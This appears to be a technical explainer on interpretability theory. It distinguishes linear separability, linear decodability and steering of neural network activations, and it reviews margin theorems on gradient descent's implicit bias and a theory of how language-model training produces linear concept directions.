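# Linear separability, linear decodability and steerable directions: three different claims about neural networks

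## What are the three claims?

A linear representation of a concept is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that corresponds to that concept. The concept may be whether a sentence is in French, whether a statement is true, or whether a user is asking for help with a crime. Researchers look for such directions in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute and how. They can use the directions to detect a concept inside a running model or to change what the model does.

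The statement that a network "represents a concept linearly" has three common meanings. The separability claim is that a flat surface separates the network's internal activations on examples that have the concept from those on examples that lack it. The decodability claim is that a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations on inputs it was not trained on. The steering claim is that shifting the activations in one fixed direction changes the network's behaviour in the intended way. These claims need different evidence, and a network can satisfy one and fail another.

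### Basic vocabulary

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and outputs another. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token position through its layers. The vector at one layer for one position is an activation, written $h$ here. An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta used in much of this research, $d$ is 4,096.

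Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. At the end, a linear map called the unembedding turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token.

A hyperplane is the set of points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, for some vector $w$ and number $b$. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The expression $w \cdot h + b$ is positive on one side and negative on the other, so every hyperplane defines a two-way classifier. The margin of a separating hyperplane is its distance to the nearest example.

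A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen, and its weight vector $w$ is the probe direction. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations while the network runs, to change the output. A common choice is the mean difference, which is the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. To ablate a direction, researchers replace the activation vector $h$ with $h - (u \cdot h)u$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

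### The claims stated formally

Separability concerns a finite labelled set. Given activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, the claim is that there exist $w$ and $b$ with

$$y_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b) > 0 \quad \text{for all } i.$$

Linear separability is an exact statement about $n$ points, and linear programming can check it. It is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. If $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points do not lie in a flat subspace of dimension less than $n-1$, the equations $w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$ have a solution for any labels $y_i$. Four thousand activations from Llama-2-7B would normally be separable even with random labels.

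Linear decodability means that a probe $(\hat w, \hat b)$ fitted on one sample from an input distribution $D$ predicts the labels of fresh inputs from $D$ more accurately than suitable controls do, such as the same probe trained on scrambled labels. The probe predicts the label $y(x)$ from the sign of $\hat w \cdot h(x) + \hat b$. Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance level is 0.5.

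A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%.

Steering concerns the output. Let $F$ stand for everything the network computes after the layer in question, and let $s$ be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers a French next word to an English one. The researcher replaces $h$ by $h + av$, where $v$ is one fixed vector and $a$ sets the strength, and measures the change

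$$s\big(F(h + av)\big) - s\big(F(h)\big).$$

The claim is that this change has the intended sign across inputs and is larger than the change from control vectors of the same length. Consistency across inputs matters because an average can hide failures. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) describes vectors that have the intended effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on some samples. Some definitions are stricter. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) require a steering vector to change the target concept without changing other concepts.

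### Two clouds in a plane

A toy example shows how much the three claims can differ. Suppose activations have two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and the concept is whether a statement is true. True statements land at or very near $(-2, 3)$, $(-1, 2)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$. False statements land at the mirror images below the horizontal axis: $(-2, -3)$, $(-1, -2)$, $(1, -2)$ and $(2, -3)$. The network has one more layer, which uses only $h_1$ and outputs "true" when $h_1$ is positive and "false" otherwise.

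The two clouds are separable by the line $h_2 = 0$, which has normal $w = (0, 1)$ and a margin of about 2. They are also decodable, because new statements from the same source fall into the same clouds and a probe will label them correctly. But moving the activation along $w$ to $(h_1, h_2 + a)$ doesn't change the answer for any value of $a$, because the last layer uses only $h_1$. Ablating the direction by setting $h_2$ to zero stops a probe from distinguishing true statements from false ones, but it doesn't change the network's answers either.

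The same picture shows why the steering claim needs control directions. Many other lines also separate the clouds, including the one with normal $(0.3, 1)$. A push of strength 4 along that vector adds 1.2 to $h_1$, so statements at $h_1 = -1$ flip from "false" to "true". This could be mistaken for successful steering with a truth direction, but a push of strength 4 along $(0.3, -1)$, which points towards the cloud of false statements, flips exactly the same answers. Both pushes change the answers only by raising $h_1$, which has nothing to do with truth.

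Real networks can behave like the toy example. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor for such sequences has to track the probability of each state given the symbols so far, and the researchers fitted probes to those probabilities. They used every sequence of up to eight symbols, so a probe could not fail on unseen inputs within that length. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the probabilities with a mean squared error below 0.0001. When they then pushed activations along the probe's directions towards chosen target probabilities, the network's predictions had an error of 0.21 relative to the correct ones for those targets. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, decoded less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.004, but its steering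 error was only 0.002, about a hundred times smaller than the first probe's.

That factor comes from a tiny network and a continuous quantity, so it may not be typical. Studies of language models also find gaps. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that probed a concept best was not the one that steered it best. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with the features the model's output was sensitive to.

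### Which implications hold

If a single pair $(w, b)$ satisfies the separability inequality for every input that $D$ can produce, then that pair is by definition a perfect decoder on $D$. But experimenters only have a sample, and its separability is not by itself evidence about new inputs, as the coin-toss labels show. Even when the population is separable, a probe fitted on a few hundred examples may find a different hyperplane that splits the sample perfectly but misclassifies other inputs.

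Linear decodability does not require linear separability. When the activations for two classes overlap, a linear probe may still classify 90% of new inputs correctly, even though no hyperplane puts every example on the correct side.

Neither linear separability nor linear decodability implies steering, because $F$ does not appear in their formulas. If we replace the layers after the one under study, its activations stay the same, so separability and decodability at that layer do not change, but the effects of steering may be entirely different. The steering formula does not contain the labels $y$, so a vector that changes the output does not necessarily distinguish inputs that had the concept from those that did not.

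Lee and colleagues describe this as a difference between the formation of a representation, the path from input to activation, and its use, the path from activation to output. Probes bear on formation; it takes an intervention to test use. The two are easy to run together because a push does always move the probe's own score:

$$w \cdot (h + av) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + a\,(w \cdot v).$$

Lee and colleagues derive the case $w = v$ and present it as the connection between intervening on a concept and measuring it. The algebra is correct, but it shows only that the intervention raises the probe's reading. In the toy plane, that reading rises without limit while the network's answer does not change.

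Researchers usually try to close the gap by ablating the probe direction, but a null result is less informative than it looks. Deleting one direction removed all the information about truth in the two-dimensional example, but it generally will not in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) stresses that a newly fitted probe may find the information again along other directions.

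### How one phrase came to cover all of this

Lee and colleagues trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper on whether people place numbers along an imaginary line. They count five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

The modern meaning draws on several lines of work. In 2013 researchers found that word vectors obeyed rough arithmetic, so that "king" minus "queen" came close to "man" minus "woman". Many probing studies followed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this work peaked in 2016–2019 and identified many kinds of information present in activations, but they caution that only limited conclusions follow from finding that information is present. Steering language models by adding vectors became popular around 2023.

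The definition that popularized the phrase came in between, from Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. They called a representation linear if each feature has a direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. (In this literature, a feature is roughly any property that a network might represent.) The definition includes neither a test on held-out data nor an intervention to change the output, but both kinds of result came to be used as evidence for it. Chris Olah, a co-author, noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that much of the cited support comes from either extracting information with a linear probe or adding a vector to influence behaviour. He also conceded that the definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they add and scale in a mathematically linear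 way.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, observe that the literature has often treated "features add up linearly" and "a linear probe can read them" as equivalent, and they prove that the two are not. Let an activation be a sum of feature directions $a_j$ weighted by strengths $z_j$, with at most $k$ of $m$ features active at once. A linear probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ then returns $\sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$, so the other active features also contribute to the reading. A nonlinear decoder can recover all the strengths from a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. Linear probes that must stay within a fixed error on every such input need roughly $k^2$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case result about idealised activations, but it means that a network's features can add up linearly even if some of them have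 no good linear probe.

Park and colleagues distinguished three readings of the linear representation hypothesis. In the subspace reading, pairs such as king and queen all differ along one shared direction. In the measurement reading, a linear probe gives the value of the concept, and in the intervention reading, adding a vector changes it. They wrote that it is "not clear a priori" how the readings relate, then unified them mathematically for a model's final layer, given a suitable choice of inner product. Measurement corresponds to the decodability claim and intervention to the steering claim. The mean difference still uses the idea behind the subspace reading. Lee and colleagues add separability as a fourth notion because Park and colleagues' formal account does not cover a probe that learns its direction from labelled examples. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation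 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims.

A separate distinction concerns how many features are linear. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which some of the features that networks use are linear directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. Smith judged the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. In a later review, Smith wished the essay had called the strong feature hypothesis wrong, especially where it adds that every direction has a meaning people can understand. Counterexamples to the strong version include days of the week arranged in a circle.

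The weak version has the opposite trouble, in that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues point out that a feature which fails the test can always be declared not to have been one of the "some". They would have every claim name its model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs, and say whether it is about formation or use. That seems right, and the last item matters most here. "Some" and "all" count features. Neither word settles whether a feature earns its place in the count by being separable, decodable or steerable. With the model, layer, concept and inputs fixed, each of the three claims can fail:

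| Claim | Object | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | A finite set of labelled activations | One hyperplane with every example on its correct side | Some weighted average of the positive examples coincides with a weighted average of the negative ones |
| Decodability | A distribution of inputs and a fitted probe | Accuracy or AUROC on held-out inputs, above that of controls | Held-out performance no better than the controls' |
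| Steering | The network's output after $h$ becomes $h + av$ | The intended change across inputs, larger than control directions produce | No change, a change on only a few inputs, or an equal change from control directions |

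## What do margin theorems prove about gradient descent?

If one hyperplane separates a dataset, infinitely many do, because a small enough tilt leaves every example on its correct side. A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to pick one solution among many that fit the data equally well. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (the measure of error) fastest. For linear classifiers, its implicit bias is to turn the weights towards the max-margin direction, which is the normal of the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximizes the margin explicitly, finds the same direction.

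Margin theorems prove something much narrower than the claim that training makes networks represent concepts linearly. They are a natural place to look for a proof of that claim because they start from gradient descent and end with a direction.

### Linear classifiers on separable data

The central result comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They consider examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a classifier that scores each input by $w \cdot x$, with no intercept. Training minimizes the logistic loss

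$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right).$$

They assume that the data are linearly separable, here by a hyperplane through the origin. Under that assumption no finite weight vector minimizes the loss. If $w$ classifies everything correctly, $2w$ does so with higher scores and a lower loss, so gradient descent makes $w$ longer without limit. Only the direction of $w$ affects the predicted classes, and the theorem identifies where that direction goes. For any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

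$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

The vector $\hat w$ is the SVM solution, the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its margin is $1/\|\hat w\|$, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log \log t$ and stays bounded for almost every dataset, so $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges to $\hat w/\|\hat w\|$.

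The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, but for almost every dataset the gap between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps.

The proof rests on the tail of the logistic loss. An example with a large score $s$ on the correct side has a loss of about $e^{-s}$, and its pull on the weights is about $e^{-s}$ too. If we flip the sign of every negative example, so that all labels become $+1$, the step that gradient descent takes is proportional to

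$$-\nabla L(w) \approx \sum_i e^{-w \cdot x_i}\, x_i .$$

As $w$ grows, differences between scores grow with it. When the example nearest the hyperplane has a score of 10 and another has 20, the nearest one pulls about 22,000 times as hard per unit of length. Eventually only the examples with the smallest score matter. These are the support vectors. Each step then adds a non-negative combination of support vectors, and because $w$ grows without limit, these steps swamp the starting point. The limit is therefore such a combination itself:

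$$\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ \hat w \cdot x_i = 1.$$

Together with the constraints, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The SVM problem is convex, so any point that meets them is the global optimum. The logarithm also comes from the exponential, because if the smallest score $s$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-s}$, then $s$ grows like $\log t$. This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which the full proof must establish.

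Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Soudry and colleagues extend the result to several classes with the cross-entropy loss, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends it to constant learning rates so large that the loss oscillates as it decreases. One can add the missing intercept as the weight $b$ on an extra input that always equals 1, but gradient descent then minimizes $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas the standard SVM minimizes $\|w\|^2$, and the two solutions generally differ.

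### A worked example

Take positive examples at $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ and negative examples at $(-1, -2)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Flipping the signs of the negatives gives the points $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ again, so there are only two constraints: $w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$ and $w_1 - w_2 \ge 1$. The vector $(1, 0)$ meets both with equality, and

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac13 (1, 2) + \tfrac23 (1, -1),$$

so it satisfies the KKT conditions. The max-margin direction is $(1,0)$, the boundary is the vertical axis, and the margin is 1.

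The positives average $(1, \tfrac12)$ and the negatives average $(-1, -\tfrac12)$, so the mean difference is $(2, 1)$, about 27 degrees from $(1,0)$. This direction also separates the classes, but with a margin of only $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45.

Gradient descent starts in the direction of the mean difference and then turns towards the max-margin direction, $(1,0)$. At $w = 0$ every example has equal weight in the gradient, so the first step is parallel to the mean difference. After that step $(1,-1)$ has a lower score than $(1,2)$, so it gets more weight in the gradient and turns the weight vector towards $(1,0)$. With a learning rate of $1/3$, the weights after $t$ steps are close to $(\log t + 0.23,\ 0.23)$ for large $t$. They are still 1.9 degrees from the max-margin direction after a thousand steps, and 0.9 degrees after a million.

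So even when the theorem applies, the direction a real training run returns depends on when the run stops. The same is true of a linear probe trained without regularization on separable activations. The theorem doesn't imply that a later direction works better on new inputs, because it covers only the training examples.

Soudry and colleagues found similar slow movement in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theorem predicts this combination, because lengthening $w$ makes the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. But the network was convolutional and all its layers were changing, so the match is only suggestive.

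### When no hyperplane separates the data

Without separability the conclusion changes. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, showed that gradient descent then follows a ray,

$$\{\bar v + r\,\bar u : r \ge 0\},$$

which in general does not pass through the origin. Roughly, one part of the data can be separated without misclassifying the rest, and $\bar u$ is the max-margin direction for that part. The offset $\bar v$ is the ordinary finite optimum for the remaining data.

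We can see both parts by adding three examples to the four-point dataset, all at $(0, 1)$, two positive and one negative. No classifier can get all three right. The first coordinate of $w$ still grows without limit, because it separates the original four points and has no effect on the new ones. The second coordinate settles at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, where the classifier gives the examples at $(0, 1)$ a $2/3$ probability of being positive. If no part of a dataset can be separated in this way, gradient descent converges to the finite weights that minimize the loss, and there is no max-margin direction.

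### Other optimizers find other directions

Which $w$ has the largest margin depends on how we measure its length. Gradient descent maximizes the smallest score relative to the Euclidean length. Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size, so all coordinates move at about the same speed. In its idealized form, Adam maximizes the smallest score relative to the max-norm, the largest absolute coordinate of $w$.

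A positive example at $(2,1)$ and a negative one at $(-2,-1)$ show the difference. The Euclidean max-margin direction is $(2,1)$. With the max-norm, the best vector whose coordinates are at most 1 is $(1,1)$, about 18 degrees away. The four-point example does not show the difference because $(1,0)$ is optimal under both measures.

Implementations of Adam add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, by default $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent, so its eventual direction is the Euclidean one. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes. When the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$, but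 the classifier is still close to the max-norm optimum at that point. If the two optima differ, getting substantially closer to the Euclidean one takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, or exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$ when the learning rate falls like $1/t$. A practical run could easily stop while its direction is still near the max-norm solution.

Batch size can also affect which direction Adam converges to. Fan and Szepesvári assume every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, when it processes one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction even without $\epsilon$.

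Two engineers could therefore train linear classifiers on the same activations and labels, reach zero training error, and end up with different directions because one used Adam and the other gradient descent. The margin theorems do not justify calling either one "the" direction for a concept.

### Deep networks and parameter space

For a deep network the word "direction" changes its meaning. Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights in all layers and $f(\theta; x)$ the network's output. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks for which multiplying every weight by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$:

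$$f(c\,\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x).$$

Networks of linear or convolutional layers and ReLU units (which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$) have this property if they have no bias terms. In that case, $L$ is the number of layers.

Lyu and Li assume that the training loss eventually falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. They call this assumption separability, but it concerns the output of the whole network. It doesn't require a hyperplane to separate the inputs or the activations at any hidden layer. Suppose we relabel the four points so that $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ are positive and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ are negative. Both pairs have their midpoint at the origin, so no hyperplane separates the two classes. Yet four ReLU units can compute $|x_2| - 1.5\,|x_1|$, which is $0.5$ on the positives and $-0.5$ on the negatives. A network that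 reached this fit in training would satisfy the assumption.

From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin, $\min_i y_i f(\theta; x_i) / \|\theta\|^L$, never decreases. The weights diverge, with a norm that grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$ at a constant learning rate. Any limit of the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ lies along a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

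This looks just like the SVM problem, but its solution is a setting of the entire network, up to scale. It contains every weight in every layer, whereas a probe direction or a steering vector has one number per coordinate of a single activation. The theorem proves that training drives $\theta$ towards a certain kind of network. It does not prove that any hidden layer of that network contains a direction for any concept. (For ReLU networks, the proof also replaces gradient descent by its idealized limit with infinitely small steps, called gradient flow.)

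There is a further weakness. In the linear case the KKT conditions guarantee the largest possible margin, but here the constraints are not convex, so a KKT point may be a poor solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that it need not be optimal even among nearby networks. Their example has two inputs, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both with a positive label, and two hidden ReLU units:

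$$f(\theta; x) = v_1 \max(0, w_1 \cdot x) + v_2 \max(0, w_2 \cdot x).$$

Suppose that at the start of training unit 1 is active on both inputs and has $v_1 > 0$, while unit 2 is active on neither. Unit 2 then has zero gradient, so its weights never change. After rescaling, the network converges to $w_1 = (0, 2)$ and $v_1 = 2$, with unit 2's weights equal to zero. Both outputs equal 1, and the squared norm of the weights is 8.

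A better solution has each unit handle one input and produces the same outputs with a squared norm of about 3.9. Tilting $w_1$ slightly, to $(\delta, 2 - 4\delta)$, also lowers the squared norm, by about $16\delta$. The output on the second input then drops below 1, but unit 2 can make up the shortfall, which adds about $7.8\delta$ to the squared norm. So there are networks arbitrarily close to the limit with a larger normalized margin, and gradient flow doesn't reach them.

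Vardi and colleagues note that standard random initialization produces such a starting point with constant probability, and that other choices of the two inputs make the limit worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. They also show that fully connected linear networks, which have no ReLU units, reach the global optimum at any depth. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, in the limiting network, every hidden unit has a nonzero input on every training example.

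### Biases, skip connections and newer optimizers

Most networks in use are not homogeneous, since they have bias terms, normalization layers or residual connections. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) allows different weights to scale at different rates. In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, for example, doubling the final bias and multiplying all other parameters by $\sqrt2$ doubles the output. Under additional assumptions about convergence, training again tends to a KKT point of a margin problem, but the norm in that problem covers only the weights with the fastest scaling rate. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, these are the weights and biases of the last layer. The weights of all earlier layers appear only in the constraints, not in the quantity that training implicitly minimizes. The theorem therefore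 gives even less reason to expect a particular geometry in the middle of the network.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks whose departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than their output, including many with residual connections and smooth activation functions. It makes a stronger separability assumption, which requires the loss to fall below a threshold that depends on the size of the departure. Under this assumption, it proves that the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem for a simplified network, the limit of $f(r\theta; x)/r^M$ as $r$ grows, where $M$ takes the place of $L$. For a block that computes $w_2 \cdot \max(0, W_1 x + x)$, this limit is $w_2 \cdot \max(0, W_1 x)$, so the margin problem does not include the residual connection.

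The choice of optimizer matters for deep networks too. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam without $\epsilon$ tends to KKT points of the max-norm problem. They also found that Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, is biased towards margins measured by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They assume that the weights converge in direction and that the limit has a positive margin. Both limits are again points in parameter space.

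### Transformers

Researchers have recently applied margin theorems to simplified transformers, where what the margin separates is often unexpected. The most direct case is *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025), which studies a transformer with linear attention that classifies a query from labelled examples in its prompt. The transformer's output is linear in the one matrix that training adjusts, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies without modification. Each "example" in the theorem is then an entire prompt, and the max-margin solution is a matrix that the transformer uses to classify the query in each prompt.

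Other results concern attention scores, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a minimal attention model must find a match earlier in its context and copy from it. Under technical assumptions, the matrix that sets the attention scores grows logarithmically with training time and aligns with a max-margin solution, until all attention falls on the correct match. The result holds for a squared-error loss, which lacks the exponential tail that the proof for linear classifiers relies on.

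Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, published in November 2026, give explicit rates for a one-layer transformer. They first train the output matrix on contexts of a single token, then freeze it and train the attention matrix $W$. Each context contains one token that determines the right prediction. They assume that some $W$ exists for which

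$$(x^* - x)^\top W q \ge 1$$

in every training context, where $x^*$ is the embedding (the input vector) of that token, $x$ is that of any other token in the context, and $q$ is that of the last token. With learning rates proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the normalized margin then comes within a constant times $(1 + \log t)/\sqrt t$ of the best possible value. The margin is a gap between the attention scores of competing tokens. The embeddings themselves are fixed and mutually perpendicular from the start, so training doesn't create the vectors that the model separates.

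Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, obtain a max-margin direction inside a transformer's activations for a different reason. They construct a model in which each layer performs one step of a version of gradient descent on labelled examples in the prompt. If those examples are separable, the model's output vector approaches their max-margin direction as the number of layers grows. Training a single attention layer to imitate one gradient step, then applying it repeatedly, produces such a model. The result shows that a transformer can compute a max-margin direction when its designers set it that task, but doesn't imply that models trained on ordinary text do so.

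### From the theorems to claims about concepts

Margin theorems alone do not establish any step of this argument: gradient descent favours large-margin separators, so a trained language model has a direction for truth, and pushing activations along it will change what the model asserts.

To apply the linear theorem to a hidden layer, we would let the $x_i$ be that layer's activations. But the theorem assumes that the $x_i$ are separable, so it cannot be evidence that they are. It also assumes that they stay fixed, while in ordinary training every layer changes at once. Soudry and colleagues point out that their result applies to the last layer of weights if the activations feeding into it become fixed and separable after some number of steps, but the result does not show that they do.

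A second obstacle is that the theorem covers only the labels $y_i$ in the training loss, not other properties of the inputs. In the four-point example, gradient descent on the original labels converges to $(1,0)$. No hyperplane separates the two points whose coordinates have the same sign, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, from the other two, and training succeeds on the original labels without changing this. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and pretraining text does not label each statement as true or false.

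The margin theorems for deep networks don't determine the geometry of the hidden layers, because many different hidden geometries can solve the same margin problem equally well. In a two-layer linear network with output $W_2 W_1 x$, we can replace $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^\top$ for any rotation $Q$. This rotates the hidden activations but doesn't change the outputs, the margins or the norm of the weights.

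These results describe how the weights change during training. They don't cover the effects of steering, which alters an activation in the middle of a computation.

The argument is good when limited to the last layer. A deep classifier usually ends in a linear map. If a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, its final weights $w$ and bias define a hyperplane with every last-layer activation on the correct side, so the activations are linearly separable by the trained labels. With more than two classes, the difference between two classes' weight vectors separates their examples. Adding $av$ to the last activation changes a two-class network's score by $a\,(w \cdot v)$, so steering also works there, at least for that score.

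All of this is true, but it follows from zero training error and a linear final layer, without any margin theorem. The theorem can also show which separating hyperplane training approaches, provided that the activations stop changing.

Linear separability of the trained classes also guarantees little about other concepts, even unions of those classes. Suppose a classifier with four classes places "cat" at $(1,1)$, "dog" at $(-1,-1)$, "car" at $(1,-1)$ and "truck" at $(-1,1)$, and uses those same vectors as its final weights. Every example gets a score of 2 for its own class and at most 0 for the others, so the classifier is perfect. But the two animals have the same midpoint as the two vehicles, so no hyperplane separates animals from vehicles. Neural collapse, in which class averages form a simplex, would rule this arrangement out, but proving that it occurs requires further assumptions.

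Margin theorems require that some setting of the weights classify every training example correctly. This is doubtful for language models, because the same context can occur in the training text with different next tokens, and then no such setting exists. Common training practice also keeps the weights from diverging. AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, shrinks the weights at every step. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result that AdamW's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with every weight bounded in size, which is a different problem from maximizing a margin as the weights go to infinity.

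The last-layer argument does cover a model fine-tuned to answer "true" or "false". The difference between the unembedding vectors of those two tokens defines a hyperplane that separates the last activations that lead to "true" from those that lead to "false". This split matches the truth on training statements that the model gets right, but the activation for a statement that it gets wrong lies on the side of the wrong answer.

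## Has anyone proved that training turns concepts into directions?

Yes, this has been proved, but only in simplified models of language and only for the last activation, the vector that the unembedding turns into scores for the next token. The main result is in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024). The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers only the labels in the training loss, while Jiang and colleagues study hidden concepts, which have no labels. In one of their theorems, training changes the activations as well as the final weights.

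### Tokens as bundles of concepts

Jiang and colleagues describe each token by $m$ yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the word is royal and whether it is female. Every combination of values has its own token, so for any one concept, the vocabulary splits into counterfactual pairs. The two tokens in a pair differ only in that concept, as "king" and "queen" do. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not its gender. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the determined ones.

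The network assigns a last activation $f(x)$ to each context $x$ and an unembedding vector $g(y)$ to each token $y$, and predicts

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}.$$

Real language models end with the same formula, but the simplified model gets $f(x)$ from a lookup table instead of a transformer. The table has one freely trainable vector for each pattern of settled and open concepts. Any two sentences that settle the same concepts in the same way therefore get the same activation by assumption, whereas a real transformer would have to learn this. Most of the decodability claim already follows from this assumption, because a new sentence always gets the vector stored for its pattern.

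A concept is "linearly encoded" in the unembedding vectors if all its counterfactual differences are parallel and point the same way. That is, there is one unit vector $u$ such that every counterfactual pair $(y_0, y_1)$ satisfies

$$g(y_1) - g(y_0) = \lambda u \quad \text{for some } \lambda > 0.$$

The length $\lambda$ may vary from pair to pair. The definition for activations is the same, except that it uses pairs of contexts that give the concept opposite values and agree on everything else. If the two directions coincide, the representation is called "matched".

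This definition falls under Park and colleagues' subspace reading and does not by itself imply separability. Suppose activations have a single coordinate. Two contexts that call for a male word lie at 0 and 5, and their female counterparts lie at 1 and 6. The difference within each pair is 1, but no threshold separates $\{1, 6\}$ from $\{0, 5\}$.

### Parallel differences from matching log-odds

The first route to parallel differences, Theorem 3 in the paper, does not involve gradient descent. When we divide the probabilities of two tokens, the denominators cancel, which leaves

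$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

Suppose the next word is female with probability 0.3, whatever its other properties. Suppose also that a trained model gives every counterfactual pair the correct log-odds, $\log(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$, in every context that leaves gender open. Then all gender differences have the same inner product with the activation in each of those contexts, so they have the same projection onto the subspace those activations span.

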